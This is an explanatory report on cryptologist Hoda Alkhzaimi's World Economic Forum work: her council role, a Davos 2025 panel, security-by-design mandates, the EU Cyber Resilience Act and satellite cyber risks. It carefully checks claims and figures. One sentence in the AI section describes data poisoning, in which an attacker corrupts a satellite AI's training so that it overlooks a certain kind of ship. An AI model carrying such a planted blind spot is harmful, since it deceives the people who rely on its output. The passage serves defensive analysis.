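# Hoda Alkhzaimi's World Economic Forum work on cybersecurity and emerging technology

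## Alkhzaimi's role at the World Economic Forum

Hoda Alkhzaimi is a cryptologist at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. She sits on the cybersecurity council of the World Economic Forum, which spells her name Al Khzaimi. Her doctorate, from the Technical University of Denmark, was in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. She is a research assistant professor and the university's associate vice-provost for research translation and entrepreneurship, which involves turning research into products and companies. She also directs its Center of Cyber Security and EMARATSEC, a research centre she founded. *Hoda Al Khzaimi*, a biography on the World Economic Forum's website, lists among her research interests the security of spacecraft, aircraft and drones, and secure hardware in the computer chip supply chain. A newer version of the biography begins with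 her twelve years in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and describes her mainly as an economic and investment adviser.

### The Forum and its councils

The World Economic Forum is a non-profit foundation based near Geneva. It brings together company heads, politicians, academics and campaigners, most visibly each January in Davos, Switzerland. Company fees pay for much of its work. Its Global Future Councils are temporary expert groups, each on one theme, with members from business, government, academia and civil society. Together, the councils have more than 700 members, according to the Forum's page *Global Future Council on Cybersecurity*.

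The Forum sets up the councils for one term at a time, and their number varies. Carnegie Mellon University's *Tepper School Researcher Named to World Economic Forum Global Future Councils* reports 40 councils, each with 20 to 30 experts, for the term from October 2020 to September 2021. The World Economic Forum (2025) counted 37 for the 2025–2026 term.

A council gives advice by publishing white papers and articles, and its members answer surveys for the Forum's larger reports. In October 2025, all 37 councils met in Dubai alongside the Forum's annual cybersecurity meeting, and the Forum conducted surveys there for three reports, including its yearly *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*.

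No government has given the Forum or its councils power to make rules. Any influence a council has comes through its members, some of whom work for bodies that do make rules. The cybersecurity council has 19 members, including its two co-chairs. Members include Despina Spanou, deputy director-general of the European Commission department for digital policy, and people who work for Israel's national cyber directorate, Ecuador's foreign ministry and Dubai's electronic security centre. Christophe Blassiau is head of information security at Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, and Confidence Staveley runs a non-profit, the Cybersafe Foundation. Alkhzaimi is one of a few academics on the council.

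### Member or co-chair

As of November 2026, the World Economic Forum lists Alkhzaimi as a member of its Global Future Council on Cybersecurity. It lists the co-chairs as Öykü Işık, who teaches digital transformation at Arizona State University, and Sami Khoury, a former senior cybersecurity official in the Canadian government. The Spanish edition of the Forum's *Global Future Council on Cybersecurity* shows that this is the council for the 2025–2026 term.

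Several biographies give her the higher rank of co-chair. The Milken Institute's *Hoda Al Khazimi*, which the American think tank posted for one of its events, lists her as "currently" co-chair. *Prof. Hoda Alkhzaimi*, a speaker page for the security conference HITB, gives her the same title. *Dr Hoda A Al Khzaimi*, a profile in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists her as co-chair "for over six years". None of the three pages is dated.

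These biographies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Milken Institute states that speakers write their own biographies and that it does not verify them. HITB printed much the same text, including the "over seventeen years" of experience, so the two count as one source. The Forum's newer biography lists her "as a co-chair and contributing member" of Global Future Councils but does not name the councils or give dates. Georgetown University in Qatar's *Conference Speakers* repeats that phrase almost word for word.

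The council's early history also does not settle whether Alkhzaimi co-chaired it for six years. Research Institute CODE's *Prof. Dreo elected as Member of the Global Future Council* (2019), a notice from a German military university, puts the membership at 19 in October 2019 but does not identify the co-chairs. Six years as co-chair would have spanned several terms and would have had to end before Işık and Khoury took over. It is quite plausible that Alkhzaimi co-chaired the council in an earlier term and that her biographies kept the title. But the claim that she co-chaired it, and especially the six-year figure, rests on those biographies. The Forum's own list establishes only her membership in the 2025–2026 term.

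### The white paper for 2027

The council's publication for this term is a white paper, *Cybersecurity's Strategic Inflection Point: A Senior Leadership Agenda for 2027*. According to the World Economic Forum's two-sentence summary on the council page, cybersecurity has become a condition of economic resilience, but the ways organisations govern, fund and measure it have fallen behind, and the paper sets out an agenda for senior leaders to close the gap. The summary contains no individual recommendations, does not mention AI, and names no authors or contributors, so it gives no basis for crediting Alkhzaimi with any particular proposal or assuming that she agrees with the whole paper.

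### Her public contributions

That problem of credit comes up with most of what the Forum publishes, because its experts appear sometimes alone, sometimes as one of several authors and sometimes only as part of a council. Alkhzaimi's contributions fall out as follows:

- Individual: a 2023 video in which she argues that the law should require security by design, meaning protection built into a product from its first design. The Forum presents the argument as hers in the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity 2023* (2023).
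- Individual: a panel at Davos in January 2025, which survives as a recording and a transcript.
- Co-authored: an article of 9 October 2025 on the cyber resilience of satellites. The World Economic Forum lists it on her biography page.
- Collective: the council's help with the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a report that the Forum produced with the consulting firm Accenture.
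- Collective: the white paper for 2027.

The World Economic Forum thanks the cybersecurity council as a body in the *Outlook*'s acknowledgements, in the same sentence as the councils on artificial general intelligence and clean air. The Forum surveyed all the councils in Dubai, so this credit may mean little more than that some members filled in a questionnaire. The Forum also states in a disclaimer that the findings came out of a collaborative process and do not necessarily represent its own views or those of all its members, so a council member can hardly be assumed to agree with every finding.

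### The Davos panel of January 2025

Alkhzaimi spoke at Davos on 22 January 2025 in a session that ran for about 45 minutes. The Forum had developed it with the magazine Wired, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity*. Katie Drummond moderated. The other speakers were the digital ministers of Malaysia and Spain, Gobind Singh Deo and Oscar López, and the heads of two security companies, Jay Chaudhry of Zscaler and Robert M. Lee of Dragos. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Cutting through Cyber Complexity / DAVOS 2025* (2025) contains automatic transcription errors, so individual words may not be reliable. The accompanying summary may not be reliable either. It credits Alkhzaimi with the figure that 66% of organisations worry about AI's effect on cybersecurity, but Drummond cites that figure in the transcript.

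Alkhzaimi said attackers are agile and well informed and can take down costly infrastructure in seconds, while governments and companies may need years to agree on a law. She called for faster and more flexible regulation, citing the example of Colonial Pipeline, the American fuel pipeline company that shut down its line in May 2021 after criminals encrypted its business computers.

The example supports the argument less than it seems to. The intruders had been inside Colonial's network for about a week before they struck. They got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and a second login check, long a standard precaution, would probably have kept them out. Within three weeks of the attack, the American government imposed its first binding security rules on pipelines, under powers it already had. The slow part was getting anyone to require the precaution before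 an attack. That still supports a version of her complaint, but it suggests a need for rules that are in place early more than for rules that can change quickly.

Gobind, the Malaysian minister, said that his country had put a cybersecurity bill before parliament in March 2024, and it was law by the time of the panel. But López, the Spanish minister, said that Spain had launched its own act only two or three weeks before the panel. The Spanish act carries out NIS2, a European Union directive on the security of essential services that member states had to write into national law by October 2024.

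Chaudhry instead blamed the inertia of large organisations, which still defend a perimeter and trust everyone inside it. He recommended zero trust, an architecture his company sells, which trusts no user, device or connection by default and keeps verifying each one. Lee said that many operators of power grids and water plants cannot see what is happening inside their own facilities, and that fixing this should come before discussing AI attacks. The Colonial case fits their diagnosis at least as well as Alkhzaimi's. The two diagnoses can both be true, since companies may neglect basic security because nobody requires it of them.

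Alkhzaimi argued that companies release AI tools to the public early because commercial growth rewards them for it, while research on making the tools responsible moves more slowly. She saw a double standard in how people have learned to excuse the tools' failures yet write strict criteria for reliability and security. "We are normalizing the fact of unreliability," she said, by treating hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce with confidence, as something poetic. She was applying to AI the complaint behind her 2023 video.

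Alkhzaimi said the technology was 30% reliable but gave no source. The figure doesn't mean much on its own, since a model may be nearly always right at one task and usually wrong at another, and models have improved a good deal since January 2025. Her point doesn't depend on the figure. Someone who relies on a tool for security needs to know how often it fails and in what circumstances, and people are less likely to measure failures they find charming.

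She then praised European regulation for its attention to risk but faulted it for leaving attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, unclear. Without attribution, she said, someone could attack through an AI platform in another region and get away with it. She named no law, but the description fits the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places duties on those who build and use them. The Act is a product-safety law and was not designed to identify attackers. The EU has had a separate system of sanctions against cyberattackers since 2019. The gap she described is still real, since sanctions have little effect on attackers whom no one can identify or whom a government shelters.

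Alkhzaimi said that a legal right to be forgotten means little when no algorithm can erase a person's traces from the internet. European law lets people demand that a company delete their data, but they must ask each holder separately, and copies that nobody knows about remain.

Alkhzaimi also wanted governments to treat digital attacks as seriously as physical ones, but some of her figures need correcting. She said an attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, disrupted 18,000 participants and cost around 10 billion euros. About 18,000 customers did install an update containing the attackers' code in 2020, but the attackers were spying, and went on to exploit perhaps a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. Ten billion dollars is the usual estimate for NotPetya, a piece of destructive malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017. Either she confused the two attacks or the error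 came from the transcript, where the phrase "NATO attack" could well be a mishearing of NotPetya. She also put the attackers' advantage at 3 to 10 trillion dollars, which she compared to the economy of Germany. That range resembles a widely repeated industry forecast of the damage from cybercrime, rather than what attackers gain, and its upper end is about twice Germany's annual output. NotPetya alone would have supported her argument, since it stopped ports and factories in several countries.

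In the last part of her contribution, Alkhzaimi answered Drummond's question about how smaller organisations and poorer countries could have fair access to cybersecurity. She said that governments need room to create their own security assets, that near-monopolies keep small firms out of the market, and that individuals need open research platforms and basic training. She warned against developing AI in a few economies while treating the rest of the world "as just deployment structures". Earlier she had blamed a "chip act" for confining hardware development to certain regions. Her complaint seems to cover both the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises factories in the United States, and separate export rules that limit who may buy advanced chips.

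Chaudhry disagreed, saying that basic protection is cheap and that what emerging economies lack is knowledge of it. He is probably right about the case he was discussing, a company with a thousand employees that wants to be safe this year. But Alkhzaimi wanted countries to be able to design and check the systems they depend on, which takes much longer and can't be achieved by buying protection from a foreign supplier. López doubted that anyone can do this fully, and said that even the United States is not wholly sovereign over AI.

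## The 2023 call to make security by design mandatory

The World Economic Forum published a video of Alkhzaimi during its Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity in November 2023. According to the Forum's summary, she argues that security by design should be mandatory throughout the development of "any new technology". In its introduction, the Forum only encourages companies and policy-makers to consider the idea. The summary omits her reasons and does not specify who would impose the mandate or how it would be enforced.

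Others made similar demands that year. In April, agencies from the United States and six partner countries published voluntary principles urging software makers to build in protection before sale, as Joshi and Masterson (2023) reported for the Forum. The European Union was close to a binding version, the Cyber Resilience Act, and its negotiators agreed on the text on 30 November 2023, about two weeks after the Forum's meeting. Alkhzaimi's demand went further than the Act in one respect, because she wanted a mandate for any new technology.

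### The general case for a mandate

Economists and security engineers have made a case for requiring security by design, though it may differ from Alkhzaimi's. A buyer can compare two baby monitors' picture and price, but not how carefully each company wrote its software. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers of good cars lose out. At the World Economic Forum's Davos panel in 2025, the Spanish minister López said that his country's cybersecurity institute was testing hundreds of connected toys and that half had security flaws. He didn't explain what counted as a flaw, but a parent in a shop could hardly have identified the flawed toys.

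If poor information were the only problem, labels would be enough. The stronger argument for a mandate is that breaches also harm people who neither made nor bought the device. In 2016, attackers used the Mirai malware to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and knock major websites offline. The cameras mostly kept working, so even a well-informed owner had little reason to pay more for a safer one.

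Advocates also argue that fixing a flaw late costs more than fixing it at the design stage, sometimes up to a hundred times more. This is the weakest part of their case. In 2016 the computer scientist Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no consistent sign that flaws became harder to fix the longer they were left. The maker of a phone app can send out a repair overnight, but the argument is much stronger for computer chips and other products that engineers can't easily change after they leave the factory.

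### Objections and replies

Chaudhry, the security executive on the Davos panel, agreed that developers need to embed security in applications from the start, but he opposed a mandate. He said that "over-regulation is always bad" and that companies have their own motives to do well. The point about motives is fair for a bank, which loses its own money in a breach, but less so for a camera maker, because other people suffer much of the damage.

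Small firms have more reason to worry, because testing and paperwork cost them far more per product than they cost large firms. Alkhzaimi complained at Davos that near-monopolies keep small firms out of the market, and a badly designed mandate could make that worse. Lawmakers can reduce the burden by matching duties to risk and giving small firms practical help, but they can't remove it entirely.

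A mandate would also slow some releases. Alkhzaimi may partly want this, since she has criticized companies that rush AI tools to the public. But delaying security fixes makes everyone less safe, so a sensible law has to let companies release security updates without new approval.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may learn to pass the checks without making their products much safer. Lawmakers can favour requirements that outsiders can verify, such as a ban on shared factory passwords, but no test can prove that a product has no flaws.

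Companies can also improve without a general mandate. In the World Economic Forum's *Outlook* survey, the share of organisations that check the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, though roughly a third still had no process for checking the tools before using them. The survey measures what customers do, so it doesn't show how carefully the makers designed the tools.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act as a test case

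The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest existing law to what Alkhzaimi asked for. It covers "products with digital elements", which includes most connected devices and software, and applies to any company that sells them in the EU.

Under the Act, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and design the product accordingly. It must not release the product with known exploitable flaws or insecure default settings. It must also record the product's software components and fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Most manufacturers may check their own compliance, but makers of firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor.

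The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* separately requires manufacturers to report attacks on products already in use. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for other severe incidents. The manufacturer reports once, through a single online platform, to the response team in the country where it has its main establishment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, normally receives the information at the same time.

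The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a vulnerability in their products, including older ones, as Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) warns. The main duties, including secure design, do not begin until 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* restated both dates in July 2026, so the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules had not changed them. It will be years before anyone can measure whether the mandate reduces breaches.

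Breaking the core security or reporting duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is 10 million euros or 2% for most other breaches, and 5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, are exempt from all fines.

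The Act does not apply to medical devices, cars, aircraft or ship equipment covered by other EU safety laws, or to products made solely for defence or national security. Open-source software that volunteers share without a commercial purpose is also exempt. Heaton (2026) points out in *The EU clock that starts on Friday* that web hosting and software sold purely as an online service fall outside the Act. But if a product can't do its job without the maker's remote servers, the software on those servers counts as part of the product.

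The Act does not exempt satellites, but it only governs products that companies put on the market. It clearly covers the dish that a customer buys for satellite internet, but probably not a satellite that an operator builds for its own network, because nobody sells it. A mandate for "any new technology" would have to cover much more than the Act does.

The Act addresses some of the objections better than others. The Commission's July guidance includes 67 practical examples, aimed particularly at small firms, but it is not binding. The first supporting technical standard appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, less than thirteen months before manufacturers' main duties begin. The law requires "appropriate" security, and without a standard each firm has to work out for itself what that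 means. Self-assessment also leaves room for box-ticking. The reporting duty may be the best check on that, because it can show the authorities which products attackers are breaking into.

### From security to resilience

In October 2024, a year after the video, the World Economic Forum published *Navigating Cyber Resilience in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, with Alkhzaimi as a lead author. The white paper describes security by design as "no longer sufficient" and recommends resilience by design. Under this approach, engineers expect some attacks to succeed and build systems that keep their critical functions running and recover quickly.

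The other lead author was Gretchen Bueermann of the Forum's staff, and twelve outside experts contributed, including Işık, so the paper's wording is not Alkhzaimi's alone. But she made the same argument in an interview for The Innovator's *The Case For Designing A Resilience-By-Design Cybersecurity Strategy*. The approach requires continuous monitoring, rapid response and learning from each incident. Alkhzaimi also endorsed resilience by design in her own name in the Forum's press release for the paper, *New Report Calls for Global Action to Drive Cyber Resilience* (2024).

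The Innovator introduces her as co-chair of the cybersecurity council. An older World Economic Forum page also lists her as co-chair, alongside Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks. The page confirms that she held the post in an earlier term, which her biographies alone could not establish, but it is undated, so the claim of six years remains unconfirmed.

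The shift from security to resilience is smaller than it sounds, because good designers have long planned for backups and recovery. The white paper still recommends rules that promote both approaches, though "promote" is weaker than "mandate". Alkhzaimi and her co-authors warn that too much regulation can stifle innovation and too little can leave serious weaknesses, but they don't say where the balance lies. Contributors from security companies, a bank and an insurer may have preferred softer language, so the paper is poor evidence that Alkhzaimi had given up on a mandate.

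The paper puts investment in emerging technologies at about $4 billion in 2018 and more than $3.2 trillion in 2024, which is almost certainly wrong. The footnote cites the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, which in 2021 estimated sales of such technologies, not investment in them, at $350 billion and forecast that sales could reach $3.2 trillion by 2025.

### Four measures for satellites

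*Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security*, a 2025 article about satellites, brings security and resilience together. AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad jointly recommend four measures in it, giving each only a sentence or so. AlBlooshi and Ahmad work for Dubai's electronic security centre.

The 2023 call is for security by design at every stage, from the first line of code to deployment. For example, engineers can program a satellite to obey only steering commands that carry a valid digital signature, but the satellite then needs the computing power to check signatures and a safe way to replace a stolen key. Both are far easier to provide before launch, and on many old satellites engineers cannot add them at all.

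Zero trust would limit the damage from a stolen password. Suppose an attacker obtains the login of a technician who downloads weather images. On a network that doesn't recheck users once they are inside, that login may also give access to the computer that fires the satellite's thrusters. A zero-trust system would check the user, the device and the permission again, and deny access. This is harder in space than in an office because a satellite in low orbit is often out of contact with its ground stations, so some of the checks have to run on board.

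The third measure is supply chain security. An operator may buy the same radio for hundreds of satellites, and if someone tampers with the radio's built-in software at the factory, every satellite could carry the same backdoor. The operator can ask for a list of components and check that the supplier signed the software, but a signature only proves where the software came from. SolarWinds customers installed a malicious update with a valid signature because the attackers had inserted their code before the company signed it.

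Finally, AlBlooshi and colleagues put resilience ahead of prevention and assume that breaches will happen. A satellite that detects suspicious commands could switch to a safe mode, in which it keeps its solar panels facing the sun and shuts down all nonessential systems. Controllers could then reload clean software from a protected copy while other satellites carry its traffic. The spare memory and satellites cost money. Safe mode also has to be hard to trigger from outside, or an attacker could use it to put the satellite out of service.

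The article does not explicitly repeat the 2023 demand for a mandate. AlBlooshi and colleagues write that governments have leverage through procurement and regulation, and that industry must stay agile. Procurement could well be the faster route for satellites because governments are among the biggest customers and can write these measures into contracts without passing a law, though it won't affect operators that don't want government business.

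### Alkhzaimi on AI and quantum technology

Alkhzaimi's fullest statement on AI at the Forum is her Davos criticism of unreliable tools. The satellite article adds one sentence, in which AlBlooshi and colleagues warn that AI-driven constellations and quantum communication satellites each bring new dependencies and potential vulnerabilities. They don't elaborate, but the 2024 white paper describes some likely dangers, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. If a satellite used AI to choose which images to send to Earth, an attacker might train it to overlook a certain kind of ship.

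The white paper classifies AI as a critical technology that needs immediate investment in protection, while The Innovator's article lists AI among emerging technologies that may become critical later. The white paper's description was more accurate even in 2024, and by 2026 AI's importance is hard to dispute.

Quantum communication satellites, such as the one in China's Quantum Experiments at Space Scale mission, can send encryption keys as single particles of light. Eavesdropping disturbs the particles, which reveals the intrusion. In the simplest arrangement, however, the satellite holds the keys, so anyone who takes control of it can read the messages they protect.

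A powerful quantum computer could also break much of today's encryption, and the white paper warns that attackers are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. The case for designing for security early is strong here, because a satellite launched now may still be flying in fifteen years, and its operators will need a way to replace its encryption in orbit. Designers could already use quantum-resistant encryption when the white paper came out, although it describes the technology as still in development. The American standards institute NIST had published its first three finished standards two months earlier, in August 2024.

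Işık, the council's current co-chair, and Vanessa Evers, who heads the Dutch research institute CWI, discuss securing AI in machines in more detail in the World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026). They argue that once AI controls robots, vehicles and drones, a cyberattack can lead directly to physical harm. They want security and safety to be part of design, standards, procurement and governance, and call for clearer frameworks for testing, certification and accountability before humanoid robots spread beyond controlled settings.

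This fits with the satellite article's emphasis on early design and government purchasing. Işık and Evers also list over-the-air software updates for self-driving cars as a possible point of interference. The same is true of satellites. Manufacturers need updates to repair flaws, but an attacker who gains control of the update system can reach every machine at once. A law that requires years of updates must therefore also ensure that manufacturers protect the system that delivers them.

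## The 2025 article on satellites: the risks

Alkhzaimi wrote the satellite article with Bushra AlBlooshi, who directs governance and risk management at Dubai's electronic security centre, and Heba Ahmad, who specialises in future studies there. The Forum published the article with a note that the views are not its own. Nothing in the text shows who wrote which part, so this report attributes its claims to all three.

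They argue that satellites have become basic economic infrastructure, and that a failure in orbit or on the ground would spread through economies and societies. Few people in the field dispute this dependence. Finance, transport, energy and telecommunications increasingly rely on satellites, according to Inside Privacy's *ENISA's NIS360 2026 Report*, a summary of findings by the EU's cybersecurity agency. Josef Aschbacher, head of the European Space Agency (ESA), told a Davos panel in January 2026 that people don't realise how dependent they are (Kuthunur, 2026, *From space to the seabed, critical infrastructure is becoming more vulnerable*). It is less clear how far a failure would spread, and whether an attack on satellites is a likely cause.

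### The four segments

AlBlooshi and colleagues describe a satellite network as a "system of systems" with four parts. The space segment is the satellites, and the ground segment is the control stations and the computers that run the network. The link segment is the radio connections, and the user segment includes dishes, modems and navigation receivers.

A fault can pass through a satellite without damaging it, because many satellites do little more than relay signals. If someone sends a harmful command from the ground, the satellite will pass it on to every modem it serves. A group of customers' modems, once hijacked, can also send so much traffic that other customers can't get through. And a false radio signal can mislead a receiver even when the satellite and its control station are working properly.

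AlBlooshi and colleagues consider the ground segment especially vulnerable because it often runs on conventional computer systems, which attackers already know how to break into. The growth of large constellations, or fleets of satellites that work together, adds to the problem. Ourahli (2026) argues in *The Earth–Space Interface* that these fleets make the space segment less vulnerable but need more antennas and receivers on the ground, which gives attackers more targets.

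### The KA-SAT attack

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband in Europe. On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers knocked tens of thousands of its customers offline. Viasat, which owns the satellite, describes the attack in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The attackers got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely. They moved through the management network to the part that controls customers' modems, then sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Meanwhile, modems in Ukraine were flooding the network with traffic, making it hard for others to stay online.

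Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had interfered with the satellite. A factory reset could restore the modems, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks because that was often quicker. Viasat gives the number of affected modems only as "tens of thousands", which is consistent with the satellite article's figure of over 40,000 terminals but does not confirm it.

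AlBlooshi and colleagues also write that the attack impaired military and emergency communications. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly. But *Hacking the Cosmos*, a 2024 report from ETH Zurich, concludes that the attack kept Ukraine's armed forces from using satellite communications to respond to the invasion. Both accounts could be true if Ukrainian units had ordinary subscriptions from a distributor. Still, the military damage may have been modest. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "huge loss in communications", but later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and used satellites as a backup.

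The best evidence that damage from the attack on Ukraine spread to other countries comes from Germany, where 5,800 wind turbines malfunctioned, according to the World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech*. The turbines kept producing electricity, so there was no power shortage, but their manufacturer, Enercon, could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

KA-SAT is the article's clearest example of a hostile cyberattack, and the EU, Britain and the United States all blamed Russia for it. It also fits the article's case for zero trust, because the attackers could do so much damage only after the network had accepted them as trusted.

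### The Starlink outage

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide on 24 July 2025. Most of its more than 6 million users, spread across roughly 140 countries and territories, were offline for about two and a half hours, as Daily Maverick (2025) reported. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's head of engineering, blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. SpaceX later explained that a software update had overloaded computing clusters on the ground, according to Mezha's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work*.

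Outside measurements support that explanation. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that terminals reconnected gradually and in no clear regional pattern. Broken hardware would probably have left a regional pattern, but a restart of the network's control software would not.

The outage affected more than household customers. It took down Starshield, SpaceX's service for military users, and disrupted mining, shipping and emergency response, according to ABI Research's *When the Sky Went Dark*. It also affected Ukraine's armed forces, who relied on Starlink in wartime.

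AlBlooshi and colleagues correctly call this a software failure, but then confuse failure with vulnerability by writing that both it and KA-SAT demonstrate "how software vulnerabilities can cascade". In security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and SpaceX's explanation involves no attacker. The outage is good evidence of dependence, but it isn't evidence of hostile intent. It also shows a limit to the safety of large constellations, since thousands of satellites can't back each other up if they all need the same software on the ground.

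Ukrainian forces lost their Starlink connection again in the autumn of 2026. In response, security chiefs in the space industry urged clear service terms and sovereign control, according to *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026). Both measures address reliance on a foreign supplier, a problem that Alkhzaimi had raised at Davos and that better-protected satellites would not solve.

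### Interference with satellite navigation

The article's third example concerns the link segment. GPS satellites transmit from about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint on arrival that a fairly modest transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the signal instead, so the receiver calculates a false position or time. The satellites keep working normally in both cases.

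AlBlooshi and colleagues write that interference has affected "thousands of flights" in Europe, without giving a source. That figure seems too low, since Sweden, Poland and other countries in the region reported to the UN's aviation body that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. "Affected" covers everything from a brief loss of signal to a diverted plane, and airliners have other ways to navigate, including inertial systems that track their own movement. But some airports had few alternatives to GPS. In 2024, Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month because landings there depended on it.

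Governments around the Baltic blame the interference on transmitters in Russian territory. Kratos, an American company that makes ground systems for satellites, describes a study suggesting that Russian early-warning satellites may also be causing persistent interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada.

Of the three examples, this one best supports the claim that the danger is constant. It supports the article's focus on cybersecurity less well, because a jammer doesn't need to break into anything, and neither zero trust nor careful coding will stop jamming. Better design can help against spoofing. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a signed navigation signal that suitable receivers can check. The main protection against jamming is a second way to navigate, which fits the article's emphasis on resilience.

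### Checking the figures

The article values the space economy at over $630 billion in 2023 and gives a projection of more than $1.8 trillion for 2035. Both figures come from a 2024 report by the Forum and the consulting firm McKinsey. As New Space Economy explains, the estimate combines a "backbone" of core activities such as satellites and launches with the "reach" of space into other industries' revenue. For example, it includes part of a ride-hailing company's income because drivers find passengers by satellite navigation. The backbone made up only about $330 billion of the 2023 total. A narrower measure from the American satellite industry's association put the space economy at $429 billion in 2025, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion*.

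The article reports its figures accurately, but revenue doesn't measure what a failure would cost. GPS is free to use, yet in 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that losing it would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. That estimate would have supported the article's argument better than any market forecast.

The count of more than 11,500 active satellites in 2024 is reasonable. Trade & Industry Development reported that the tracking company Look Up counted 13,026 on 1 October 2025, 2,477 more than a year earlier. That implies about 10,550 in October 2024, and more launches followed before the end of that year. Trackers also differ on what counts as active. The number has since risen to 16,819, of which 11,041 belong to Starlink, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Active satellite population “rises 29% in last year to nearly 17,000”*.

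The 80% commercial share is plausible too. The May 2023 edition of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Satellite Database* (2005) listed 7,560 working satellites, 63% of them American commercial satellites alone. Starlink has grown much larger since then. But "commercial entities" suggests a more varied group than exists, since one company now operates nearly two-thirds of all active satellites.

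The claim that more than 1,700 satellites launched before 2000 are still operational is wrong. The world had only 1,016 working satellites of any age in July 2012, according to Grego (2012) in *UCS Satellite Database Update*, which used the same database, and only 1,381 at the end of 2015, according to The Space Report. Via Satellite's *Satellite Figures Estimated* (2001) cited a US Space Command figure of around 700 active satellites in October 2001. Nearly every satellite from before 2000 that works today must have been working then, with rare exceptions such as AO-7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974 that went silent in 1981 and started working again 21 years later. The true number must therefore be below about 700, and is probably far lower, because satellites of that generation were built to last 10 to 20 years.

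The article gives no source for the figure. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue, Jonathan's Space Pages, listed 1,726 dead satellites in the upper part of low Earth orbit in July 2025, so the authors may have mistakenly used a count of dead satellites, though this is only a guess.

The article also goes too far in calling these satellites "impossible to patch or retrofit". Engineers can often send new software to an old spacecraft. In 2024, NASA repaired Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977 and by then 24 billion kilometres away, by moving some of its code to a different part of its memory. But many old satellites lack the computing power for modern encryption, and engineers can't add it. Long life does create a security problem, as the article says, but it affects a small and shrinking part of the world's fleet.

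### What attackers hit in 2025

A year after the article appeared, the Forum published a summary of the most detailed public count of attacks on the space sector. Poirier (2026), in *Space cybersecurity*, reports that a study at ETH Zurich identified 407 cyber operations in 2025, by 139 attackers against at least 183 organisations. The operations hit ground stations, users' modems and the office networks of space companies, but none targeted a satellite in orbit.

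Most of the identified attackers were hacktivists, who attack for political reasons. Their most common method was to overload a website or service with traffic, which usually causes inconvenience rather than serious harm. Some operations did more harm, including one that cut satellite communications on Iranian oil tankers and another that disrupted South Africa's weather service. Attacks also rose during political crises. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports more than 67 attacks during the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025.

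The total depends heavily on the method. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, explains that researchers searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Hacktivists advertise their attacks on such channels and have reason to exaggerate, while spies keep quiet. Researchers must also decide whether every attack on a company like Boeing counts as an attack on the space sector. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2025 Space Threat Assessment* counted only about 117 public incidents from January to August 2025, less than half Poirier's monthly rate. But it too reports that attackers rarely need to exploit the spacecraft themselves.

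This is good evidence for what AlBlooshi and colleagues write about weak ground systems, and for their remark that satellite operators fight off attacks daily, although much of that is ordinary crime. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs*, even the more sophisticated campaigns of the past year began with phishing (deceptive messages that trick staff into giving attackers access).

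The study does not support an urgent need to harden the satellites themselves. Poirier warns against taking comfort from the count of zero, because most satellites carry nothing that could detect an intrusion. That is a fair warning, but a lack of sensors can't count as evidence of attacks, since it only means nobody knows whether they are happening.

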